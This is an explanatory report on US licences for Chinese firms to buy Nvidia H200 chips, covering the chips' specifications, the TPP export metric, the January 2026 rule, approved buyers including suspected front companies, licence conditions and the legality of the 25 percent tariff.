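# US licences for Chinese firms to buy Nvidia H200 chips, and why none had shipped by May 2026

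## What is the H200, and how did it become legal to sell to China?

The H200 is a chip that the American company Nvidia sells to data centre operators for training and running AI models. Nvidia (2023) announced it in November 2023 as part of its Hopper generation. For the next two years, US export rules blocked almost all sales of it to China, while American AI companies began moving to a more powerful generation, Blackwell. In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that "approved customers" in China could buy the H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to allow this. On 14 May 2026, Reuters reported that the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but that Nvidia had not delivered any.

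### What the chip does

The H200 is an accelerator, a processor that does a narrow range of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, very fast. It works alongside an ordinary processor that handles everything else. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. Running the finished model, called inference, keeps them fixed and combines them with the user's text. Both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and an accelerator does many of them at the same time.

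Computing speed and memory bandwidth limit how fast this goes. Computing speed is usually given in trillions of operations per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which numbers move from the chip's memory to the units that do the arithmetic.

Llama 2 70B, a Meta model that Nvidia uses in its own speed comparisons, has 70 billion parameters and fills 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. To produce each fragment of a word for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so this takes about 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic, some 140 billion operations, takes less than 0.1 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. The arithmetic units are therefore idle nearly all the time, and faster memory would help this user far more than faster arithmetic.

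Operators partly solve this problem by using each read of the parameters to serve many users. Training gets even more work out of each read because the chip processes large batches of text together, so computing speed is more often the limit.

The H200 differs from the H100, the Hopper chip that came before it, only in its memory. Nvidia lists the same computing speeds for eight-chip systems of either kind, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second to the H100's 3.4 or so. Nvidia reports that, with this change, the H200 runs Llama 2 70B 1.9 times as fast as the H100, and the older and larger GPT-3 1.6 times as fast. These are Nvidia's own tests, and in both of them the H200 handled larger batches than the H100, which is much of what the extra memory is for.

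Nvidia made the H20 for China, to fit under American limits on computing speed. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, it performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about 15 percent of the H200's speed. But it has 96 gigabytes of memory, and its memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second is higher than the H100's and close to the H200's. When the chip's specifications came out, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, estimated that it would outperform the H100 by over 20 percent at running language models. The H20 was therefore quite good for inference, though poorly suited to training.

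Blackwell improves on the H200 in both respects. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has 180 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of up to 8 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia's *Components*, a hardware guide for data-centre builders. Its 16-bit computing speed is a little over twice the H200's.

### How US rules measure a chip

American export rules boil computing speed down to a single number, total processing performance, or TPP. The formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is

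TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The industry counts that as two operations, hence the 2, and "2 × MacTOPS" is normally just the speed on the chip's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. A chip that halves the size of its numbers can usually handle twice as many of them, so multiplying by the bit length puts the different formats on one scale. The bureau's example is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. Where the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

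Datasheets need some care here. Chipmakers like to quote speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips over numbers that are zero, and TPP counts only "dense" ones, with nothing skipped. Nvidia gives the H200 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity. The dense figure is half of that, about 989 trillion, so:

H200: 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

By this measure the H200 has about 6.7 times the power of the H20. Reuters, in *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), quoted "almost six times" from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The two figures may differ only in wording, since a chip that is 6.7 times as fast is 5.7 times faster.

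| Chip | 16-bit speed, dense (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | about 2,370 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | about 15,800 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | about 15,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 180 GB | up to 8 TB/s | about 36,000 |

TPP doesn't account for memory, so it gives the H100 and the H200 the same score, although the H200 runs models considerably faster. It also overstates how far the H20 trails the H200 in answering a chatbot's users. Blackwell's lead over the H200 also depends on the measure and the task. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has about 2.3 times the TPP of the H200. The Institute for Progress put Blackwell's advantage at about 1.5 times for training and five times for inference, while research by Nvidia found a factor of ten on some tasks, Reuters reported.

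### Licences, and the controls of 2022 and 2023

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled product to a named buyer, but it does not oblige anyone to make the sale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences for AI chips. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS decides which products need a licence for which destinations, and it consults other agencies on applications.

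It also publishes a review policy, which tells exporters how officials will approach an application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from a refusal, and few companies apply. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application without presuming a refusal. A presumption of denial can therefore make a chip practically unsellable in China without an outright ban, as it did for the H200 until January 2026.

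The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022, mostly for military reasons. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited the vast resources Beijing was putting into modernising its forces, and its strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology also serves the military. BIS revised the rules a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that AI models trained on advanced chips could help design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The revision simplified the technical limits and extended the controls to many more countries. It also set a presumption of denial for licence applications to export to China, and to companies headquartered there even when the chips were going elsewhere.

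Under the revised limits, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for China. The H200, which Nvidia announced four days before the revision took effect, has more than three times that. A lower tier began at 2,400, and the H20 was about 30 points below that. A second test, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the silicon and is meant to catch chips that are small but efficient. A chip with the H20's TPP needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to stay under the limit. Nvidia lowered the H20's speed without shrinking its area by using a large Hopper chip with much of it switched off. Wccftech counted 78 working processor blocks out of a possible 144.

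Nvidia designed its new China chips very quickly. About two weeks after the revision appeared in the Federal Register, Patel and colleagues wrote that the company already had samples and that mass production was due within a month.

### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 remained Nvidia's main AI chip for China until April 2025, when the Trump administration stopped its sale there by requiring a licence for it too. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August it asked for 15 percent of the revenue from the Chinese sales in return.

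By then, Beijing had told Chinese companies to stop buying H20s, citing security concerns (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). Some White House officials concluded that the main beneficiaries were Huawei, the Chinese technology group that makes competing AI chips, and other Chinese suppliers. They began to consider allowing sales of a better chip that China might accept.

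On 8 December 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. He said he had told President Xi Jinping, who "responded positively!" The offer excluded Blackwell and Rubin, the generation due after Blackwell (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). Similar terms would apply to Nvidia's American competitors AMD and Intel. The government's share rose to 25 percent. Trump's post gave the figure as "$25%", and a White House official confirmed that he meant a percentage. The government would collect this through a tax on the chips as they entered the United States from Taiwan, where they are manufactured, and American officials would inspect them before they went on to China. According to Reuters, Trump did not give a number of chips or specify the conditions.

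Trump publicly defended the decision as good for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials saw it as a compromise between selling China Blackwell chips and selling it no American chips at all, which they thought would help Huawei. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites another person familiar with the matter, who said Trump thought the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance.

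The announcement needed a new rule to take legal effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) came into force on 15 January 2026. ECRA allowed BIS to issue it without a vote in Congress or public comment. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and, this time, a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits and AMD's comparable MI325X also qualifies, but the B200 exceeds both.

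The new policy covered only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from other countries stayed under the presumption of denial, so an H200 made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States to benefit. Exporters also had to meet conditions on supply, customers and testing, and a new tariff on chips of the same class was introduced at the same time (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

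In mid-January 2026, Nvidia could apply to sell H200s to a Chinese company with some chance of approval, though BIS could still refuse. It was much less clear whether Chinese companies would buy them. Reuters had reported in December that Beijing was telling companies not to use American technology. When the rule came out, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a remark by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200.

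## Which Chinese firms were cleared, and for how many chips?

The Commerce Department did not announce its H200 approvals. The first names became public on 14 May 2026, in a Reuters story based on anonymous sources. Trump was in Beijing that week for a summit with Xi, accompanied by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Six months later, a US House committee released the department's records, which confirm the story's main points but also include 300,000 AMD chips that it did not mention.

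### The Reuters report of 14 May

Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but that Nvidia had not delivered any chips. A longer version of the story, Aaj News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), named three of the buyers: Alibaba, which runs online shops and a large cloud business; Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat; and ByteDance, which created TikTok. A shorter version, Reuters' *US clears chip sales to 10 China firms as Nvidia eyes breakthrough*, added the online retailer JD.com.

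The same three people said that the department had also approved a handful of distributors, including the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn. Two of the three said that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, either directly from Nvidia or through a distributor.

Only Lenovo confirmed any of this on the record, saying it was "one of several companies approved to sell H200 in China" under Nvidia's export licence. The Commerce Department declined to comment, and Nvidia, Foxconn, the four named buyers and the two Chinese government bodies that Reuters asked did not respond. Lenovo's statement supported what the sources had said about distributors, but only the anonymous sources gave the number of buyers and the limit of 75,000.

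As Lenovo's wording shows, the licence belongs to the exporter, Nvidia, so a company such as Alibaba could be "cleared" without having ordered any chips.

The United States approved the sale of fewer than 750,000 chips by Nvidia, but more than that across the programme as a whole. Multiplying ten buyers by 75,000 H200s each therefore gives the wrong total for both.

### The government's own table

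Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. On 19 November the committee used a power under ECRA to publish licensing records, including a table of applications to sell H200-class chips to China. The table shows their status as of 11 May, three days before the Reuters story of 14 May.

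According to this table, companies had asked to send 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS had issued 21 approvals covering 879,868 of them, or 25.5 percent. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release accompanying the records, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), rounded the figures to 3.4 million and "more than 879,000". The table listed every approval as "Approved, not shipped", so Reuters' sources were right that no chips had been delivered.

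Nvidia held 17 of the approvals, for 579,868 chips. AMD held the other four, for 300,000 chips, about a third of the total. Reuters had written only about the H200, and AMD's part in the programme was easy to overlook until the records came out.

| Buyer | Main business | Chips approved | Share of all approved chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | Messaging, games, cloud | 150,000 | 17.0% |
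| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | Internet search | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| JD.com | Online retail | 41,300 | 4.7% |
| BYD | Electric cars | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other approvals | | 566,568 | 64.4% |
| Total | | 879,868 | 100% |

The 75,000 chips in the Reuters story were a limit for each buyer, and several buyers were approved for far fewer. Nvidia's approvals averaged about 34,000 chips each. Baidu and BYD were approved for all the chips they had requested, 43,000 and 4,000 respectively, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg reporting. Requests for Alibaba totalled 950,000 chips, and BIS approved the maximum of 75,000.

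AMD's four approvals average exactly 75,000 chips. If the same 75,000-chip ceiling applied to AMD, all four must have been for the maximum.

Tencent's 150,000 chips could be consistent with the 75,000-chip limit in at least two ways. Tencent could have had 75,000 chips from each manufacturer, or the limit could have applied separately to its subsidiaries. BIS did license individual units of larger groups. In July, The Standard's *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidias H200 chips documents show* named ZTE Kangxun Telecom, part of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, as an approved buyer of H200s, and a subsidiary of the cloud company Kingsoft as an approved user of AMD chips. If the limit applied to each subsidiary separately, a large group with several licensed subsidiaries could obtain far more than 75,000 chips.

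The numbers of firms are harder to compare, because one company can appear in more than one licence. Reuters counted about ten buyers and a handful of distributors, which is close to Nvidia's 17 approvals, but those approvals may not cover 17 different companies. By November, people familiar with the approvals were telling the New York Times that roughly two dozen Chinese firms could buy or handle H200s. They included Tesla's Shanghai company among these firms, so "Chinese" here seems to describe where a business operates as much as who owns it.

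The same people said that Baidu, BYD and Tesla Shanghai each had approval for tens of thousands of chips. But the May table lists only 4,000 for BYD. BYD may have received a larger licence later, or the sources may have been imprecise.

Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, a period that began with Trump's announcement and included the January rule change. Outsiders learned of the approvals in mid-May, but the Reuters story was not reporting a decision the department had just made for the summit.

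### Buyers on the Chinese military companies list

Four of the buyers are on the Chinese military companies list, the Pentagon's list of firms that it says are linked to China's armed forces. Together they account for:

150,000 (Tencent) + 75,000 (Alibaba) + 43,000 (Baidu) + 4,000 (BYD) = 272,000 chips

This is 31 percent of the chips BIS approved. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from receiving licensed exports, so the approvals were legal. But they were awkward for an administration that had promised to sell only to "approved customers" in a way that protected national security.

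Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which quoted the remark, noted that the records count approvals, not shipments. As of 11 May, no chips had been sent under these licences.

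Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025, long before Trump moved to allow H200 sales. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, then named the three companies again in June. ServerNews concludes that they were not on the list when BIS issued their licences. On that account, only Tencent's 150,000 chips, or 17 percent of the total, were licensed for a company on the list at the time. Another 122,000 were for companies that the Pentagon designated afterwards.

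BIS officials knowingly licensed sales to a designated company in Tencent's case, but apparently not in the others. The February list still gave them reason to worry, even though the Pentagon withdrew it, because anyone at BIS who approved one of the three companies after that had some warning of what the Pentagon thought.

McGuire drew the broader conclusion that the approvals put in doubt "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". The figures can't settle that, because BIS may have known about the military links and decided, rightly or wrongly, that the H200 was old enough, or the conditions strict enough, to accept the risk.

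### New Matrix and Maginfra

The cases of two little-known companies are more troubling for BIS, because they raise the question of whether officials knew who the customers were.

New Matrix passed the department's review early in 2026 and received permission to build Nvidia's chips into AI servers. Reporters who visited its registered address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, found a bare, unfinished space with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was not in the building's directory, staff at the park's management office had no record of it, and there was little sign of it online, according to Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, a Turkish translation of their New York Times investigation.

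The company was 17 months old when the investigation came out on 7 November, so it must have been founded around June 2025, when BIS still applied a presumption of denial to H200 exports to China. It was less than a year old when it received its approval.

An empty office is weak evidence, since a young company may register an address before it moves in. The ownership records are more worrying. Corporate filings link two of New Matrix's main owners to businesses associated with Li Bin and Wise Road, the private equity firm he founded, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation. The Commerce Department put Wise Road on its Entity List in 2024. American companies need a licence to supply a firm on that list, and BIS is likely to refuse. Two analysts told the New York Times they believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix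 did not respond to the newspaper.

In July, Reuters named the server maker Maginfra among the companies approved to buy H200s. In September, the New York Times found that Maginfra's office seemed unused. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a much larger server maker that is on the Entity List. The Times also reported that two other approved companies, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had ownership ties to suppliers of the Chinese military.

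A server maker is a particularly sensitive customer because it passes the chips on, and the United States depends on it to deliver them to the right place. Baidu, by contrast, would presumably install the chips in data centres that it runs itself. If a server maker's owners are hidden, officials can learn very little from the name on the licence about where the chips will end up.

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House committee, went further than the newspaper. He described New Matrix and Maginfra as suspected "smuggling fronts" and said, "Both are fake companies." His committee's press release referred to them as "possible chip-smuggling fronts". The records show that Nvidia named the two firms in its applications. Mast spoke of what it would mean "if" BIS had approved them, although Reuters and the New York Times had already reported such approvals. Neither the reporting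 nor the release includes evidence that either company smuggled an H200, and no government agency has announced a finding that they are fronts.

In Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, expressed concern that neither the department nor Nvidia was doing enough to check that customers followed the licence terms. Nvidia chose which companies to put in its applications, and it was in a good position to find out whether they had working offices.

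### How BIS reviewed the applications

The committee said that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Diversion means that a product ends up with someone other than the customer named in the licence. A low rating may well be reasonable for a company like Baidu, which has a large business of its own to run on the chips, but it is much harder to defend for New Matrix. Since the rating was the same in every application, officials would have needed other information to decide which ones to examine more closely, and what they used is not public.

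*Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a report that The Information, a technology news outlet, published on the day the committee released its records. Three people with knowledge of the matter told the outlet that Kessler had pushed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said that in some cases he told staff to approve exports over the objections of other government departments.

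The allegation is serious but fairly narrow. The sources were anonymous, and only two of them said other departments had been overruled. Speaking in November, the sources said the pressure had come "in recent months". It isn't clear how many of the 21 approvals in the May table, if any, Kessler obtained in this way.

An earlier Bloomberg report, based on accounts from more than 20 people, found that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its workforce, and that approvals for chipmakers were taking months. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* says that Kessler insisted on personally examining nearly every licence application and told companies to "simply call him to have a license approved".

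The two accounts, one of Kessler hurrying applications along and the other of him holding them up, could easily both be true. If nearly every decision has to wait for him, most applications will move slowly, while the few he cares about can move fast. The quality of the review would also depend heavily on his own judgement, with fewer experienced staff to catch a company like New Matrix.

Checking applicants against existing lists would not have solved this, because a company could be absent from the Entity List even though officials had concerns about it. New Matrix was not on the list, although Wise Road was. In July, Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the department had added no Chinese companies since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. Reuters had earlier reported that the department held off listing more than 100 companies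 flagged as security risks because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

BIS denied that it had been careless. A spokesman told the New York Times that the bureau carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. He added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. These are reasonable points, but they mostly concern what happens after a licence has been issued. Kessler had also told Congress in July that his enforcement unit was "overburdened". According to Legis1, he was asking for another $215 million, which would bring the bureau's budget to $450 million and pay for more than 300 new officers.

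After the committee published the records, BIS told CNBC that Congress had received information about denials as well as approvals, and that several government agencies take part in licensing decisions. The second point does not really answer The Information's report, which alleges that Kessler went ahead without consulting other departments. Those departments can object to an application only if someone consults them.

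Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said the review and licensing process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". The records lend some support to his point about volumes, most obviously in Alibaba's case. Rizzo had earlier told the New York Times that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". AMD said it complies with US export law. In their reported replies, neither company explained why New Matrix and Maginfra had seemed suitable customers.

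Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, gave the most favourable reading of the figures. He told CNBC that the approvals were "not that many", and that officials seemed to have approved about one chip in four. This did not look to him like an agency "approving everything they got willy nilly".

The arithmetic is correct, but Alibaba has a large effect on it. The company accounts for more than a quarter of all the chips requested, but only 75,000 of those approved. Excluding Alibaba, BIS approved 804,868 of the 2,494,160 chips requested, or nearly one in three. Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all now on the Pentagon's list, got everything they asked for. Some companies may also have asked for more chips than they expected to get, which would make the approvals look stricter.

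Still, Rasgon has a point. BIS was plainly not granting every request, and a limit of 75,000 chips constrains a company that wants 950,000. But the ratio measures how many chips BIS was prepared to let China have. The approval of New Matrix is better evidence than the overall total of whether BIS knew enough about the companies receiving the chips.

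## What conditions did a licensed sale have to meet?

Even after BIS approved a customer, a sale had to meet the January 2026 rule's conditions on the chip, the American market and the customer. The rule also required every shipment to pass through the United States for testing, and the chips were subject to a new 25 percent tariff on entry. BIS added its own terms to individual licences, and Nvidia and the government spent several weeks in early 2026 arguing about them.

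### Which chips qualified

In the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the Bureau of Industry and Security set the ceilings at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, and a chip has to be below both. A TPP of 21,000 is equivalent to about 1,312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. The H200 fits with room to spare:

TPP: 15,800 out of 21,000, or 75 percent

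Memory bandwidth: 4,800 out of 6,500 GB/s, or 74 percent

The applicant must also report the chip's memory capacity, peak power consumption and interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). The rule sets no limit on any of the three, although interconnect bandwidth matters a great deal when thousands of chips train one model together.

Only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out are eligible, and the applicant must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. This prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip for China just below the limits, as it did with the H20 under the 2023 rules.

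### American supply and the 50 percent cap

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer, existing or new, for any of its advanced chips. It must also certify that making the chips for China will not use up foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and the H200's foundry is TSMC in Taiwan.

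Taken literally, the foundry condition is very demanding. Vivian Dong, a lawyer at the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, points out in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that TSMC makes the H200 with the same manufacturing processes as Blackwell and Rubin, and that its capacity is severely constrained. TSMC could therefore have used the capacity for almost any new H200 to make another chip for an American customer. Nvidia could easily meet the condition with H200s it already had in stock. For new ones, BIS would have to accept Nvidia's account of what TSMC would have made instead.

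The volume cap is more precise. For each chip model,

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to customers in the United States

The rule's introduction defines the cap by products shipped, while the binding text uses total TPP. The two are equivalent for a single model, because every H200 has the same TPP. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. BIS had approved 579,868 Nvidia chips by 11 May. If they were all H200s, Nvidia would need to ship at least 1,159,736 to American customers to deliver them all. AMD would need to ship 600,000 chips to American customers to deliver its 300,000, if those were all one model.

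The American total is counted from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so sales from 2024 and 2025 still count. China could therefore receive more H200s than the United States in a given year, particularly as American companies move to Blackwell. The 50 percent cap is a weaker protection than it seems because it limits China's share of all the H200s ever sold, rather than its share of each year's sales.

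### The customer and its users

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Companies on the Entity List cannot be party to the sale. Neither they nor military users may have remote access to the chips, which matters because many cloud customers rent chips over the internet.

To prevent such access, the exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's "Know Your Customer" (KYC) procedures, which are the buyer's checks on who its own customers are. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and give BIS a list of intended cloud users who are located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. This list might be short for an American cloud company, but Alibaba rents computing power mainly to Chinese businesses, so its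 list could be very long and out of date within a day.

Cloud companies also may not transfer the weights (learned parameters) of models trained on the licensed chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. On a literal reading, they could not do this with a model trained on licensed H200s, but the rule does not mention open models, and BIS may not have intended to stop their release.

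The military ban covers military users and uses, but not every company with military connections, so BIS could license 150,000 chips for Tencent while Tencent was on the Pentagon's list. The Entity List also doesn't automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries. The Commerce Department wrote a rule to include those at least half owned by listed firms, but the United States postponed it for a year as part of its October 2025 trade truce with China.

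Even a strictly civilian buyer might later help the Chinese military, because the same AI model can serve both. A ban on military use of the chips does little to stop the military from using what a company learns from them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected the line between civilian and military AI to blur further, including in democracies (CNAS, 2026). It noted that the Pentagon had contracts worth $800 million with four American AI companies.

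### Testing in the United States

Before any shipment leaves for China, an independent laboratory has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or the sale beyond its testing fee. It can test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason.

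The test guards against a fairly small risk, because the H200 is a mass-produced chip with well-known specifications and Nvidia would have little to gain by secretly sending China a better one. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the testing as a check on "performance and security", but the requirements in the rule concern performance. The vaguer wording was unhelpful because the Chinese government was already suspicious of chips that came through American inspectors.

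A stronger reason for testing the chips in the United States is that it lets the government charge a tariff on them.

### How the 25 percent share works

In August 2025, Trump openly asked Nvidia for 15 percent of its H20 revenue in exchange for export licences. Two provisions of US law are obstacles to such a deal. The Export Control Reform Act provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence, and the Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported ..."

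An import tariff avoids both provisions, at least formally. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary finds that those imports threaten national security. H200s shipped from Taiwan to China would not normally enter the United States, so the tariff would not apply to them. But the January rule brings them into the country by limiting the easier review to chips exported from the United States and requiring that they be tested there.

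Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January in a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). It took effect on 15 January, the same day as the BIS rule. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, public bodies and most other domestic uses, and the commerce secretary can add more exemptions. The law firm White & Case summarised the products still subject to the tariff as those "not intended for use in the United States" (*President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*).

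The route of a licensed chip is therefore:

1. Nvidia applies to sell to a named Chinese customer, and BIS issues a licence.
2. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
3. The chip enters the United States, where the importer pays 25 percent of its value.
4. A laboratory tests a sample of the shipment, and Nvidia sends its certificate to BIS.
5. The chip leaves for China, where customs officials decide whether to let it in.

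US customs often refunds the duty on goods that a company later exports, a system known as drawback. The proclamation rules out these refunds, as the law firm Gibson Dunn noted. Otherwise, the government might have had to return most of the tariff money. Companies probably can't avoid the tariff by using foreign trade zones, where they can store goods and re-export them without paying duty, because BIS requires the testing to take place in US customs territory and these zones are outside it for tariff purposes.

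The tariff is a share of the chip's value when it enters the United States, which may differ from the price the Chinese buyer pays. It is due only when chips arrive, so the government collects nothing from a licence alone. Nvidia told investors in its report for the quarter to 26 April 2026 that it had earned no revenue from the H200 licences and that any chips it shipped would incur the tariff.

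### Is the charge legal?

The proclamation and the BIS rule treat the payment and the licence separately. The rule does not mention the 25 percent payment, and the main text of the proclamation does not mention China or export licences. Much of the legal argument is about whether a court would accept this separation.

Dong thinks it should not. She argues that the government has only moved the payment from the licensing office to customs, and she quotes Trump's remark that "the United States is getting 25 percent" of the chips' dollar value. On this view the tariff is a charge for a licence, which ECRA forbids. The government could reply that nobody pays to apply, since a company owes nothing if its application fails or if it gets a licence but ships no chips.

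That reply makes a fair point about the ban's wording but a weaker one about its purpose. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), an analysis by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research staff, found no court decision interpreting the ban.

To fall under Section 232, the tariff must also genuinely adjust imports. In the proclamation, Trump justified it by the country's dependence on foreign factories, noting that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. But the tariff exempts most of the imports behind this dependence and falls mainly on chips that enter the country because BIS requires it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The timing also makes the tariff harder to defend, because Trump announced the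 25 percent share on 8 December, two weeks before the commerce secretary sent him the report on which the tariff is based.

The government has some good arguments that the tariff is lawful. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed a president to charge licence fees on imports under Section 232. In February 2026 it ruled that a different law did not authorise Trump's tariffs, but observed that Section 232 does authorise duties. The tariff also has at least some connection to domestic manufacturing, because a company could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States.

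The Export Clause is probably the more serious problem. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports, because they directly burdened exporting, but it has allowed general taxes, such as an income tax, that exporters pay along with everyone else. A tariff that exempts nearly all domestic uses looks much more like the taxes the court rejected. The government can answer that it collects the money on import, and that the tariff might also apply to some chips for domestic use. It would struggle to defend the charge as a fee for a service, since the amount depends on the chips' value and a private laboratory does the testing. Congress could amend ECRA or Section 232 to permit the arrangement, but it cannot authorise a tax on exports.

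A court can rule on any of this only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. Nvidia has little reason to, because the government might stop issuing licences if it could no longer collect the charge. Dong argues that many others could sue, including rival chip suppliers, cloud companies that might lose Chinese customers, and American buyers facing higher prices. The Congressional Research Service was less sure that they could. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but only for access to company records.

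### The argument over licence terms

The rule let BIS and the other reviewing departments set the terms of each licence, which caused the first delay. According to a source quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026), the government indicated in late January that it would approve sales to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not agreed to the know-your-customer (KYC) requirement as drafted, or to some other conditions.

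Nvidia replied that it was only an intermediary and could not accept or reject conditions on its own, since its customers would have to comply with them. It said that KYC was "not the issue", but that the terms had to be "commercially practical" or buyers would turn to foreign alternatives. Nvidia had a point about being an intermediary, because the rule makes it responsible for certifications that depend largely on what a Chinese company does in its own data centres.

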